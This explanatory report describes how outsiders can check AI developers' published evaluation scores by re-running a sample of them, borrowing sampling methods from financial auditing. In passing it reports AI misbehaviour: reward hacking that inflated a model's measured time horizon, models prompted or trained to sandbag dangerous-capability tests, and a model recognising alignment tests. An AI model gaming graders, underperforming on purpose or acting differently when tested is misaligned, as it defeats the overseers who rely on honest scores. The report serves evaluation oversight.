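# Re-running a Sample of Developers' AI Evaluations to Verify Reported Results

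## What it means to re-run a developer's evaluation

Companies that build AI models test the models themselves and publish the scores. These developer evaluations measure ordinary skills such as programming, and also dangerous ones, such as whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon or break into a company's network unaided. Customers, investors and governments rely on the scores, but few of them can tell whether a given score is right. One way to check is for an outsider to re-run the evaluation, giving the same model the same tasks in the same setup and comparing the new score with the published one. Repeating every test would cost too much, so the checker repeats a sample, much as a financial auditor examines only some of a company's transactions.

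Suppose a developer releases a model with a system card, the document in which AI companies describe a new model, the tests they ran on it and the safeguards they added. The card reports that the model solved 76 of 200 tasks taken from AI research work, or 38%. The company has promised stricter security for any model that reaches 40%, so this one falls four tasks short. A checker then gets access to the model and repeats the test with the same tasks, tools, time limit and marking rules. This time the model solves 88 tasks, or 44%.

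The checker now has to explain why the two results differ. The developer may have invented its figure, made a mistake in the marking, or given the model worse tools than the card describes. The checker may have received a slightly different version of the model. The results may also differ without anyone having done anything wrong, because a model given the same task twice will often answer it differently. Most of the difficulty of re-running an evaluation is telling these explanations apart.

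### How a test produces a score

Every evaluation starts with a model and a set of tasks. The harness is the software that feeds the tasks to the model, collects its answers and scores them. The grader does the scoring, and may be a simple comparison with a stored answer, a program that checks whether the model's code works, a human expert or a second AI model. The score is usually the share of tasks that the model got right. A model that has to act over many steps, as an agent, also needs a scaffold, which consists of the tools, instructions and control loop that let it try something, look at the result and try again. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses "harness" to include the scaffold.

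The test setup can change the score a good deal. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.5 model did better on simulated cyberattacks when the scaffold condensed the earlier parts of a long session, which kept the relevant material available. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, raised the budget in its own cyberattack test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at 100 million. The 38% in the invented case therefore depends on the scaffold, budget and grader as well as the model, and a checker who wants to repeat it has to know all of them.

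### Four kinds of outside check

A re-run shows whether the reported score can be reproduced, though even a perfect re-run cannot show that the test was worth running. According to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, re-runs also tend to reveal small details that matter. The original test may contain a coding mistake, or the score may change a lot with the wording of the prompt or the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. To find such problems, the checker needs a near-identical version of the model and the full original procedure, from exact prompts to scoring rules, which the Forum concedes is often difficult to achieve.

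That question calls for a method review, in which an outsider reads the design of a test and asks whether it measures what the developer thinks it measures. The Forum gives the example of "capture the flag" exercises in cybersecurity, which may test the ability to attack real systems or only skill at puzzles. A reviewer can examine this without using the model, and re-running the test would not settle it. In the invented case, the reviewer might notice that all 200 tasks take an hour or two, while the worry is about research projects that take months. But someone who only reads the design will miss bugs that appear when the test runs, and cannot confirm that the developer got 38%.

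Re-scoring means grading a model's saved answers again. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, did this with its own runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model can complete with a stated reliability, measured by the time a human would need. The first grading put GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes were reward hacking, in which a model gets credit through a shortcut in the task or the grader. When METR disallowed those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI. Re-running the evaluation with the same grader would probably have produced another misleading estimate near 13 hours.

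Re-scoring existing answers also takes less work than generating new ones, and it avoids the randomness of fresh answers. But if the answers come from the developer, the checker has to trust that they are the real ones and that none are missing.

Finally, a checker can design a new test that addresses the same question in a different way. The Forum calls this a robustness assessment and distinguishes it from "confirmation", its term for checks on the developer's own work. New tests are good at revealing when a score depends on the particular questions used. If the original questions had leaked into the model's training data, a re-run would reproduce the inflated score, while new questions of equal difficulty would produce a lower one. New tests are much weaker evidence about whether the developer reported its results honestly. If the checker writes 200 new research tasks and the model solves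 half of them, the developer's 38% may still be an accurate report of its own test.

### Which misreporting a re-run can expose

Misreporting means publishing a result that misstates what the tests showed, whether or not the developer lied. The reported score can be too low as well as too high. A developer wants a high score on a programming test but a low one on a test for dangerous abilities. A poor setup, with few attempts, a small budget and a poorly designed scaffold, can produce that low score.

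| Form | Example | Can a re-run expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The developer publishes a score without running the test, or alters the result | Yes, if the invented figure is far enough from the true one |
| Careless error | A bug in the grader rejects correct answers | Yes, if the checker writes a new grader |
| Undisclosed favourable setup | The system card describes one attempt per task; the developer allowed ten | Yes, if the checker builds the test from the published description |
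| Selective reporting: the best run | The developer runs the test ten times and publishes the best score | Sometimes; the gap may be small enough to pass for chance |
| Selective reporting: the missing result | The developer runs a test, dislikes the score and never publishes it | No |

A checker looking for careless errors or favourable setups has to choose between reusing the developer's harness and building a new one. Reusing it repeats the evaluation most faithfully, but also copies any bug or hidden advantage. A new harness built from the published description can catch both, but some results will also differ from the reported ones only because the description was vague.

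It is hard to tell from a single re-run whether a developer published only the best of its runs. Suppose that scores from repeated runs of a test are normally distributed around a true score of 60%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true score, so the developer would publish about 63%. The checker's re-run is subject to the same variation, so a 3-point gap between the two scores could easily be due to chance and would not be good grounds for an accusation.

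A result that the developer never published cannot be re-run at all. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that public information rarely lets outsiders tell whether a developer softened or withheld negative findings. A checker who works from the list of published scores will not come upon the missing one, however many of the others hold up. Finding it takes access to internal records, or staff who are willing to talk. (Some published evaluations resist repetition too, for instance because the tasks are secret.)

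A faithful re-run of a poor test reproduces its flaws, such as broken tasks and leaked questions. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, is a subtler problem. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for covert misbehaviour, looked for it in GPT-5.5 by giving the model reason to think that high scores might block its release. The model answered correctly anyway, which is reassuring, and a re-run would presumably have confirmed it. But OpenAI reports that Apollo also read the model's written reasoning and found clear signs in 52% of those samples, and in none of the comparison samples, that the model recognised an alignment test. A model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it, and the score alone would not show this.

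### Outside checking as of December 2026

Developers accept re-running in principle. The Forum lists it first among its forms of confirmation, ahead of method review and a "holistic review" of how the developer reasons from test results to a conclusion about safety. Assessors might repeat whole sets of tests when the risk is high and money allows, but the Forum reports that they more commonly concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. The 38% in the invented case fits that description well. Member companies use these practices or have considered them, but no standard requires any of them to invite a checker.

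How much a reader should believe after such a check depends on what the checker had to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one particular system. Level 1 is the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for every frontier developer, meaning one whose systems are no more than a year behind the state of the art. At Level 2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach this level soon. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Only at Level 4 could auditors rule out that the company had deceived them in a way that matters.

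A re-run alone ranks low on that scale, because the checker repeats a test that the company chose and usually has only the company's word that the available model is the one described in the system card.

The main attempt to go further than a re-run is the use of embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a developer with access to its models and records during training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model, shortly before release, could not have caught recent incidents that arose much earlier in development. The same objection applies to any re-run of a system card score. In September 2026 the leading companies committed to giving embedded evaluators "employee-like" access, as Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) records. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,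 made his pledge on 12 September, and ten days later OpenAI published the principles it wanted assessors to work under. Constantin's *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test* (2026) summarises these principles, which give developers time to fix problems before publication and let them request redactions.

The first pilots followed on 16 November, when OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Little of their work involves re-running evaluations. METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, comes closest to checking reported results. It will review OpenAI's alignment evaluations, which is method review, and read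 transcripts from earlier runs, which would allow some re-scoring.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week pilot. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and may ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish anything about models that exist only inside the company. In return, Transluce can disclose which requests OpenAI declined, and the board committee that oversees safety at OpenAI receives the full report. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a harsher view from other researchers, that the programme falls far short of what OpenAI had promised.

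By early December Apollo, one of the four groups, was in open dispute with its host, OpenAI. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had taken the whole assessment to cover "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access" that the company had in mind, and objected to an attempt to influence decisions during talks. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports both statements. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had said earlier that the terms fell below its standard for a credible embedded evaluation.

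The November announcements by Apollo Research and OpenAI allow a partial check. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working for four months on four questions: whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can draw out such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. OpenAI's announcement, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), lists the same four as claims for Apollo to assess in two stages. OpenAI promises selected public and unreleased models, training checkpoints, evaluation results and monitoring systems for the first stage.

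One part of one model's training is much less than that. The two stages give some support to Chen's word "initial", and "selected" leaves the choice to OpenAI. But the long list is already part of the first stage, and it includes "models" in the plural, so the published wording seems to favor Apollo's position. The contract could still support the opposing position, and Brundage and colleagues note that the terms of such contracts rarely become public.

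A checker who re-runs a published test on a released model, using access that any customer can buy, needs much less goodwill from the developer, so the method interests people who expect none. A June 2025 proposal for verifying international agreements on AI includes partial re-running, in which inspectors would repeat part of a developer's workload to check the developer's reported evaluations of itself. Each government in such an agreement must allow for the possibility that the other is cheating. Repeating only part of the workload takes less work, but it is an effective check only if the developer cannot predict which part the inspectors will pick.

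## How financial auditors decide what to check and how much

Financial auditors also judge the whole by examining a part, and they have been working out how for about a century. Many early audits covered every transaction of the year, according to *Audit sampling* (1983), a guide from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. Companies became too large for this in the early twentieth century, and auditors began to test selected items, with no agreed rule for how many. In 1955 the profession published several accountants' plans for the same case-study audit, and "no clear-cut pattern" emerged. Auditors now have a more orderly procedure, which starts with deciding how large an error would matter.

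### How large an error matters

Materiality is the size of error that would change a reasonable reader's decision. The definition in IAASB's *Materiality in Planning and Performing an Audit* (2010), the international standard, covers omissions as well as wrong figures, and includes small errors that add up to a material amount. Auditors usually start from a percentage of a figure that readers watch, such as 5% of profit before tax for a manufacturer or 1% of total revenue or spending for a charity. At 5%, a manufacturer with a pre-tax profit of $20 million would have a materiality of $1 million.

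Readers may care about much smaller errors in particular entries, such as managers' pay or a drug company's research costs, so the auditor sets a lower figure for those. Other errors matter because of their nature. A $50,000 payment would normally be trivial next to $20 million, but it matters if it was a bribe. The IAASB expects auditors to consider the nature of any error they find, but accepts that it is not practicable to design tests for errors that are material only because of their nature.

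An auditor who looked only for single errors of $1 million could pass four errors of $300,000 each, which together exceed the limit. Auditors therefore plan their work around a lower figure, called performance materiality, which might be $700,000 in this example. The gap leaves room for small errors that add up and for undetected errors. Auditors set the figure by judgment rather than by formula, based on what they know about the company and the errors found in earlier audits. When sampling from one account, the auditor also sets a tolerable misstatement, which is the most error that account could contain without making the financial statements as a whole materially wrong.

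### How much risk to accept

Audit risk is the risk that the auditor approves accounts that are materially wrong. Auditors break it into three parts:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a material error arises. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks fail to catch it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests miss it too. A material error goes undetected only if all three happen, so the auditor multiplies the three probabilities.

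Suppose the auditor will accept an audit risk of 5% and sets inherent risk at 100%, the worst case. If the company's controls would catch a material error half the time, control risk is 50%, and detection risk can be as high as 0.05 / (1 × 0.5), or 10%. If the controls would catch nothing, detection risk could be no higher than 5%, and the auditor would have to test more.

*AS 2315* is the sampling standard of the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the US. It splits detection risk further, into the risk that an auditor's comparisons miss a material error and the risk that tests of individual entries miss it. The comparisons usually come first, and set the figures against earlier years, forecasts and each other. If they miss a material error 30% of the time and the company's controls miss it 50% of the time, the test of individual entries may miss it up to 0.05 / (1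 × 0.5 × 0.3), or 33%, of the time. The PCAOB presents this as a planning aid, not a complete formula, because each input is a judgement.

The control figure is especially hard to judge where fraud is possible. Controls that catch half of all honest mistakes may catch none of the entries that a finance director falsifies. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), the handbook for audits of US federal agencies, includes a model letter warning clients that auditors are more likely to miss fraud than error, because people may collude, forge documents or override the controls.

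### Three ways to draw a sample

**Attribute sampling** estimates how often something goes wrong. Suppose a company requires a manager to approve every invoice before payment. The auditor defines a deviation as an invoice paid without approval, takes all the invoices paid in the year as the population, and confirms that the list is complete. The auditor then sets a tolerable rate, perhaps 5%, the highest deviation rate at which the control would still be worth relying on. The auditor uses that rate, the desired confidence, and the expected number of deviations to determine the sample size.

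Next the auditor draws invoices at random, so that a $10 invoice is as likely to be chosen as a $10,000 one. Random selection also keeps the company from predicting which invoices to tidy up. Taking every tenth item from a list is simpler, but it can produce an unrepresentative sample if the list has a pattern. The AICPA gives the example of a construction payroll arranged in teams of ten, each with a crew leader and nine workers. Taking every tenth name from it selects either all the crew leaders or none of them. If the paperwork for a chosen invoice is missing and no other evidence can replace it, the auditor counts the invoice as a deviation.

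GAO provides a table for judging the result at 90% confidence and a tolerable deviation rate of 5%. The auditor can rely on the control after finding no deviations in 45 items, at most one in 78, or at most two in 105. GAO forbids an auditor who finds one deviation in 45 items from testing 33 more and using the second line of the table. The table assumes that the auditor chose the sample size in advance. If the true deviation rate is 5%, the control will pass a fixed sample of 45 about 10% of the time. Allowing the extra 33 items gives the control a second chance to pass and raises that to about 14%.

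The sample also has to grow if the auditor expects some deviations, because the closer the expected rate is to the tolerable rate, the more observations it takes to tell them apart. At 95% confidence and a tolerable rate of 5%, the AICPA calculates a sample of 59 items when the auditor expects no deviations, 93 when the expected rate is 1%, and 361 when it is 3%. It gives the last figure only as an illustration and does not suggest that such a large test would be worth its cost.

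In **monetary-unit sampling**, the auditor treats every dollar in a balance as a separate item and samples dollars instead of invoices. Each sampled dollar selects the whole account it belongs to, so larger accounts are more likely to be selected.

In one of the AICPA's examples, customers owe a company $500,000, and the auditor can tolerate an overstatement of $15,000. The auditor accepts a 5% risk of passing a balance that is overstated by that much. At that risk level, the auditor divides the tolerable error by 3 to get an interval of $5,000, then draws one dollar from each interval, for 100 draws in total. Dividing by 3 works because, if $15,000 of the $500,000 is false, each draw has a 97% chance of missing it, and all 100 draws will miss it just under 5% of the time.

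The auditor picks a random starting point between 1 and 5,000, say 2,000, and examines the accounts that contain the 2,000th dollar, the 7,000th, the 12,000th and so on. An account of $5,000 or more is certain to be selected, while an account of $2,500 has a 50% chance.

Each sampled account below $5,000 represents a whole $5,000 interval. If the books show that a customer owes $100 and the true figure is $30, the entry is 70% overstated, and the auditor projects an error of 70% of $5,000, or $3,500. Even if the only errors are two accounts of $10 and $20 that turn out to be worth nothing, the projected error is $10,000. When the auditor allows for chance in the selection, at the same 5% risk, the overstatement could be as much as $31,500, more than twice what the auditor can tolerate.

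The method is much worse at finding understatements. A $10,000 debt recorded as $100 has only a 2% chance of being selected, and one recorded as zero cannot be selected.

**Discovery sampling** is for cases in which the auditor expects no errors and wants to be confident of finding at least one if they are common. The AICPA treats it as attribute sampling with an expected error rate of zero. The sample size is easy to derive. Let p be the share of items that are wrong. A random item is sound with probability 1 − p, and in a large population n random items are all sound with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find at least one error with confidence c, the auditor needs this probability to be no more than 1 − c:

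(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − c

Taking logarithms of both sides, and reversing the inequality because ln(1 − p) is negative, gives the smallest sufficient sample:

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%, an auditor needs to check 59 items and find no errors (ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = 58.4, rounded up). The PCAOB's example uses 60 items, and GAO uses 58, which gives 94.9% confidence. Lower error rates require larger samples, with 149 items for 2% and 299 for 1%. If controls and comparisons have already provided much of the evidence, the auditor may accept a 33% risk of missing a 5% error rate, which requires only 22 items.

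If an auditor checks a sample of 59 items and finds no errors, it means that if 5% or more of all the items had been wrong, the auditor would very probably have found at least one error. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that fewer than 5% of the items are wrong, because that probability also depends on how likely errors were to begin with.

### What changes when there are only 40 results

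Population size hardly affects sample size when the population is large. At a tolerable rate of 5% and an expected rate of 1%, the AICPA calculates a sample of 93 items for populations of both 5,000 and 100,000. For a population of 50, however, the same method requires 45 items.

Suppose a developer publishes 40 results and two of them are false. The discovery rule gives a sample size of 59 for this 5% error rate, but there are only 40 results to check. The rule also assumes that removing an item leaves the error rate unchanged, whereas in a population of 40, each sound result that the checker sets aside makes the remaining ones slightly more likely to be false.

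If 2 of 40 results are false and the checker re-runs 10 chosen at random, 30 go unchecked. The first false result has a 30/40 chance of being among those 30. If it is, the second has a 29/39 chance of being there too, because 29 of the other 39 results are unchecked. The chance of missing both is therefore 30/40 × 29/39, or about 56%, which leaves a 44% chance of finding at least one. This assumes that every re-run is conclusive, but real re-runs often aren't.

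If 2 of 40 results are bad, the chance that a random sample of n misses both is (40 − n)(39 − n) / (40 × 39). For 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%. It is 5.8% with 30 re-runs and 4.6% with 31, so the checker has to repeat 31 of the 40 results. *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit* (Rivest, 2006) gives the approximation N(1 − e^(−3/b)) for the sample size needed for 95% confidence, where N is the number of items and b the number of bad ones. With N = 40 and b = 2, this also comes to about 31.

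| False results among 40 | Chance that 10 random re-runs find at least one | Re-runs needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 38 |
| 2 | 44% | 31 |
| 5 | 78% | 18 |
| 10 | 96% | 10 |

A small random sample will therefore expose a developer who reports many false results, but it will probably miss one or two false results. Auditors have the same problem when a population is small. Under IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish audit regulator's edition of the international standard on sampling, they can gather evidence in other ways, because sampling a small population is often inefficient. If they expect a lot of error, they may examine every item.

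### Checking the largest items and projecting the rest

Even in a large population, the PCAOB tells auditors to examine every item for which they cannot justify the risk of sampling, such as any entry whose error alone could exceed the tolerable amount. This approach suits accounts because they tend to contain a few very large entries and many small ones. In one AICPA example, a company has spent $2 million on new equipment and buildings, with five purchases accounting for $1.6 million and 400 others for the remaining $400,000. The auditor examines all five large purchases and then decides whether the 400 small ones need sampling.

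The AICPA works through the whole procedure using a hypothetical electrical supplier whose 1,100 customers owe it $4.25 million. The auditor, Jones, can tolerate an error of $130,000. He examines all five balances above $50,000. He divides the rest into two groups by size, which makes the balances within each group more alike and so reduces the number he has to check. He samples 73 of the 250 larger balances and 37 of the 845 smaller ones, and finds three overstated balances in all.

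| Group | Recorded total | Amount checked | Error found | Projected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five largest balances | $500,000 | $500,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Other balances of $3,000 or more | $2,500,000 | $739,000 | $6,300 | $21,300 |
| Balances under $3,000 | $1,250,000 | $62,500 | $750 | $15,000 |
| All | $4,250,000 | $1,301,500 | $8,050 | $37,300 |

To project an error, Jones divides it by the share of the group's money that he checked. He checked 5% of the money in the smallest balances, so the $750 error there becomes $15,000. The error in the five largest balances stays at $1,000 because he examined all of them. The total of $37,300 is far enough below the $130,000 limit for Jones to accept the balance. If the total had been close to the limit, he could not have safely accepted the balance, because a different sample might have put the total over it.

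A company will often want to treat an error as a one-off so that the auditor doesn't project it onto the unchecked items. IAASA allows this only in "extremely rare circumstances", and the auditor must do extra work to establish that the error does not affect the remaining items. The auditor also looks into the cause. If the errors share a feature, such as the same branch or type of transaction, the auditor may examine every item with that feature. Deliberate errors call for a wider investigation than accidental ones, whatever the amount.

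### How well the methods fit AI evaluations

Jones could add up his errors because they were all in dollars, but evaluation results have no common unit. If a checker finds that one published score is 6 points too low on a test of cyberattacks and another is 2 points too high on a mathematics test, the two errors have no meaningful total to compare with a materiality figure. Monetary-unit sampling has a similar problem, because it bases each item's chance of selection on its recorded amount, and a test result has no such amount. A checker could weight each result by importance, but the weights and any total error calculated from them would be judgements.

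Attribute and discovery sampling transfer more easily, since they only require the checker to decide whether each result is right or wrong, but the error rate they measure is less useful than in a financial audit. Invoices are much alike as tests of whether managers approve payments, so a 5% failure rate is informative about how well the control works. If 5% of 40 evaluation results are false, the consequences depend on which two. Errors in two routine mathematics scores might not change anyone's decision, while one false score that keeps a model just below the threshold for stricter security could matter more than the other 39 results together.

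In accounting terms, that false score is material by its nature, and auditors do not design their tests to find such errors. This gap is tolerable in a ledger because the important entries are usually also the large ones, where auditors direct most of their effort. The size of a test score does not show how important it is, so the checker has to ask what each result is used for. The auditor's habit of always examining the most important items is probably the most useful one to borrow.

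The risk of dishonesty strengthens the case for doing so. If a bug in a shared grader has spoiled 12 of the 40 results, 10 random re-runs will include at least one of them 98% of the time. But a developer who falsifies results may need to falsify only one, and 10 random re-runs would miss it 75% of the time.

Besides testing samples, auditors study the company's controls, compare its figures with other evidence and look for items missing from the books. A sample of recorded debts can't reveal an unrecorded one, so auditors check payments made after year-end for bills that should have been recorded earlier. The nearest equivalent for AI evaluations would be to check the developer's internal log of every test it ran. A checker who sees only the published scores has no basis for relying on the developer's internal reviews. In the audit risk model, control risk is then 100%, and the re-runs have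 to provide almost all of the assurance.

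## Choosing which AI results to re-run

A checker who can afford only a few re-runs from a new system card can choose them much as an auditor chooses items to examine. The checker first lists every result. Test scores have no dollar value to rank them by, so the checker can rate each result for how serious an error would be and how likely one is, then multiply the two ratings. The checker re-runs everything in the top group and a random sample of the rest, so that every result has some chance of being chosen. The FDA, the US drug regulator, uses a broadly similar scoring model to pick clinical trial sites for inspection.

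### Listing the claims

System cards are long. *Section 8*, an outside summary of the appendix to Anthropic's card for its Claude Mythos Preview model, covers pages 218 to 244. Headline numbers can also be less specific than they look. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), which describes a public database of AI test results, traces one headline score, GPT-5's 0.994 on the mathematics benchmark MATH, to the advanced part of a set called MATH-500. The checker's list therefore needs to include the model, the exact set of questions and the scoring rule for each entry.

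AI models can do some of this reading. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, had two models from different companies read 40 technical reports and list what each developer presented as new. Both had to give a quotation and page number for every claim, and a script confirmed that the quotations were real. Even so, 53 of the 104 claims appeared on only one list. Test scores are easier to spot than claims of novelty, but a checker should probably still merge two models' lists and settle the differences by hand.

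### Scoring consequence

A result is consequential if an error in it could change a decision, which is the auditor's test of materiality applied to a single result. The invented 38% on AI research tasks is highly consequential because the model would cross the 40% threshold for stricter security if its true score were only slightly higher. Suppose the same model leads its nearest rival by 12 points on a mathematics benchmark. A 5-point error there would be embarrassing, but the model would still lead, and a customer choosing between the two would make the same choice. The AI research score should therefore rank far above the mathematics score, even though the mathematics lead would be more useful in advertising.

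It is often unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its newest models did not cross its "CB-2" threshold, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", according to *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of the system card. Since February 2026 Anthropic has also moved away from pass-or-fail thresholds and towards overall assessments of risk, according to *Section 2* of the outside summary. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* adds that Anthropic took protective measures both for the threshold it considered crossed and for CB-2, so it was already making important decisions in unclear cases below a threshold.

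Where there is no clear line, the checker can ask which results would have changed the overall judgement if they had come out differently. Those results may be hard to re-run. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that Anthropic's case for placing a later model below CB-2 depended on evaluations that need a lot of human work, which makes them expensive to repeat. Such results should still get a high score. If the checker selects one and cannot re-run it, they should report it as unverified instead of quietly substituting an easier test. Otherwise a developer could avoid scrutiny by relying on tests that nobody can repeat.

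### Two directions of incentive

Developers gain from high scores on useful abilities, because customers compare them. They usually gain from low scores on dangerous abilities, because a high one can delay a release or require costly safeguards. (Cybersecurity is a mixed case, since a company selling security tools may want to show customers a high score.)

A low score can be deliberate. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI testing, describes an experiment in which researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on dangerous-capability tests while keeping their scores on harmless ones. The researchers could also train models to hide particular abilities or to hit a chosen score.

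A developer could get a similar effect by testing the model with its safeguards on. On Anthropic's cyber tests, Claude Mythos 5 scored far ahead of the older Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because Fable's safeguards detect such tasks and pass them to the older model. Anthropic disclosed this in *Claude Fable 5*. If a developer published only the score with safeguards on, readers could not tell what someone could do after getting around them.

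Honest mistakes in published results probably also tend to favour the developer, because developers are more likely to catch the mistakes that make their results look worse. A team that gets a disappointing programming score will look for a bug in the harness, but it has less reason to look when its model gets a reassuringly low score on a bioweapons test.

### Warning signs of error

The checker can score the likelihood of error by counting five warning signs: missing settings, a changed method, omitted trials, a surprising change from the previous model, and no report from outside the company. A result with none of these still gets a score of 1, because multiplying by zero would remove it from consideration.

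A useful checklist comes from McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, who consulted 23 experts to write a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests. Most of it would suit other tests too. They want developers to state, among other things:

- the exact model version and the safeguards active during the test
- how the testers tried to draw out the model's best performance
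- how they graded the answers, and whether they compared an automated grader with human ones
- the number of runs, the uncertainty, and an average or maximum score
- which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" the dangerous ability

STREAM is a standard for reporting, so a developer could follow it perfectly and still run a bad test. When publishing a detail could help people misuse a model, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer give it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. If the developer has done this, the checker need not treat the omission as a warning sign.

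**Missing settings** are too common to help much in choosing which results to re-run. Reuel and colleagues checked 101,843 results for the most basic information needed to repeat each test. They required the temperature and maximum output length for all tests, plus the harness, evaluation plan and limits on the agent for agent tests. At least one item was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and no agent test included the plan or the limits. For the 180 pairings of a model and a benchmark where both the developer and an outsider had reported results, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic information on average and the developers supplied none.

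Some of these gaps may come from how the database gathers results, partly by copying them from leaderboards. But if nearly every result has missing settings, they can't help the checker choose among the results. It makes more sense to count a missing setting as a warning sign only if it could plausibly change the score, as the token budget could in an agent test.

**Results that only the developer has reported** need similar care. In the same database, only one party had reported results for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, but that party was often not the developer. Developer-only reports made up 15.1% of the pairs for agent benchmarks, 12.5% for general benchmarks and 0.8% for safety benchmarks. The safety figure is probably a poor guide to the dangerous-capability tests in system cards, since developers often build those privately. A second report is reassuring only if it agrees with the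 developer's, and scores from different parties often differ.

**A changed method** can affect the result even when the developer has a good reason for the change. For its o3 model, OpenAI replaced the multiple-choice format of ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures, with open-ended questions. McCaslin and colleagues report that OpenAI wanted a harder and more realistic test. But a harder test also tends to produce a lower score, which favours the developer when the test measures a dangerous ability. Readers also can no longer compare the result with scores on the original version.

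**Omitted trials** are hard for outsiders to detect. The best clue is a single score reported without the number of runs, or a maximum reported without an average. Claims to have beaten a rival also deserve suspicion, because developers re-ran the rival models under one common setup in only 8 of the 40 reports that Türkoğlu examined. A claimed lead may therefore partly reflect a difference in testing.

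Whether a **surprising change** in a score is suspicious depends on whether the developer wants the score to be high or low. On a programming test, the checker should be wary of a sudden jump from the previous model. On a dangerous-capability test, a flat score is more suspicious if related useful abilities have improved a lot. Real progress can also be abrupt, so a surprising change only justifies a closer look.

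Developers make careless mistakes in system cards. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after publication, changing the effort level given for one result and the model name on several figures. It corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 six days after publication, changing a stated limit of 1 million tokens to an unlimited budget. A checker working from the first version of the Opus 4.8 card would have given the model too few tokens and might have blamed Anthropic for the lower score.

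### A worked example

Suppose a system card contains twelve results and the checker can afford six re-runs, all costing the same. The checker scores each result's consequence from 1 (no serious decision depends on it) to 5 (an error in it could change a safety decision by itself). The likelihood score is the number of warning signs, with a minimum of 1.

| Invented result | Developer prefers | Consequence | Likelihood | Product | Chance of re-run |
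|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research tasks: 38%, threshold 40% | Low | 5 | 4 | 20 | 100% |
| Fixing failed biology experiments: 52%, one of several tests behind a weapons judgement | Low | 4 | 4 | 16 | 100% |
| Unaided network attacks: 1 of 5, threshold 2 | Low | 5 | 3 | 15 | 100% |
| Software engineering: 81%, up from 60% | High | 3 | 4 | 12 | 70% |
| Harmful requests refused: 99% | High | 4 | 2 | 8 | 50% |
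| Medical questions: 91% | High | 3 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| Office tasks in a web browser: 72% | High | 2 | 2 | 4 | 30% |
| Resisting malicious instructions hidden in web pages: 98% | High | 4 | 1 | 4 | 30% |
| Legal document review: 88% | High | 3 | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| Graduate-level science questions: 94% | High | 2 | 1 | 2 | 20% |
| Competition mathematics: 97%, 12 points ahead of nearest rival | High | 1 | 2 | 2 | 20% |
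| Translation: 96% | High | 1 | 1 | 1 | 15% |

The checker re-runs the three results with products of 15 or more, which leaves three re-runs for the other nine. Each of the nine gets a guaranteed 10% chance, and this uses up 0.9 of a re-run on average. The checker shares the remaining 2.1 in proportion to the products. These add up to 42, so each point is worth 2.1 / 42, or 5 percentage points:

chance of re-run = 10% + 5% × product

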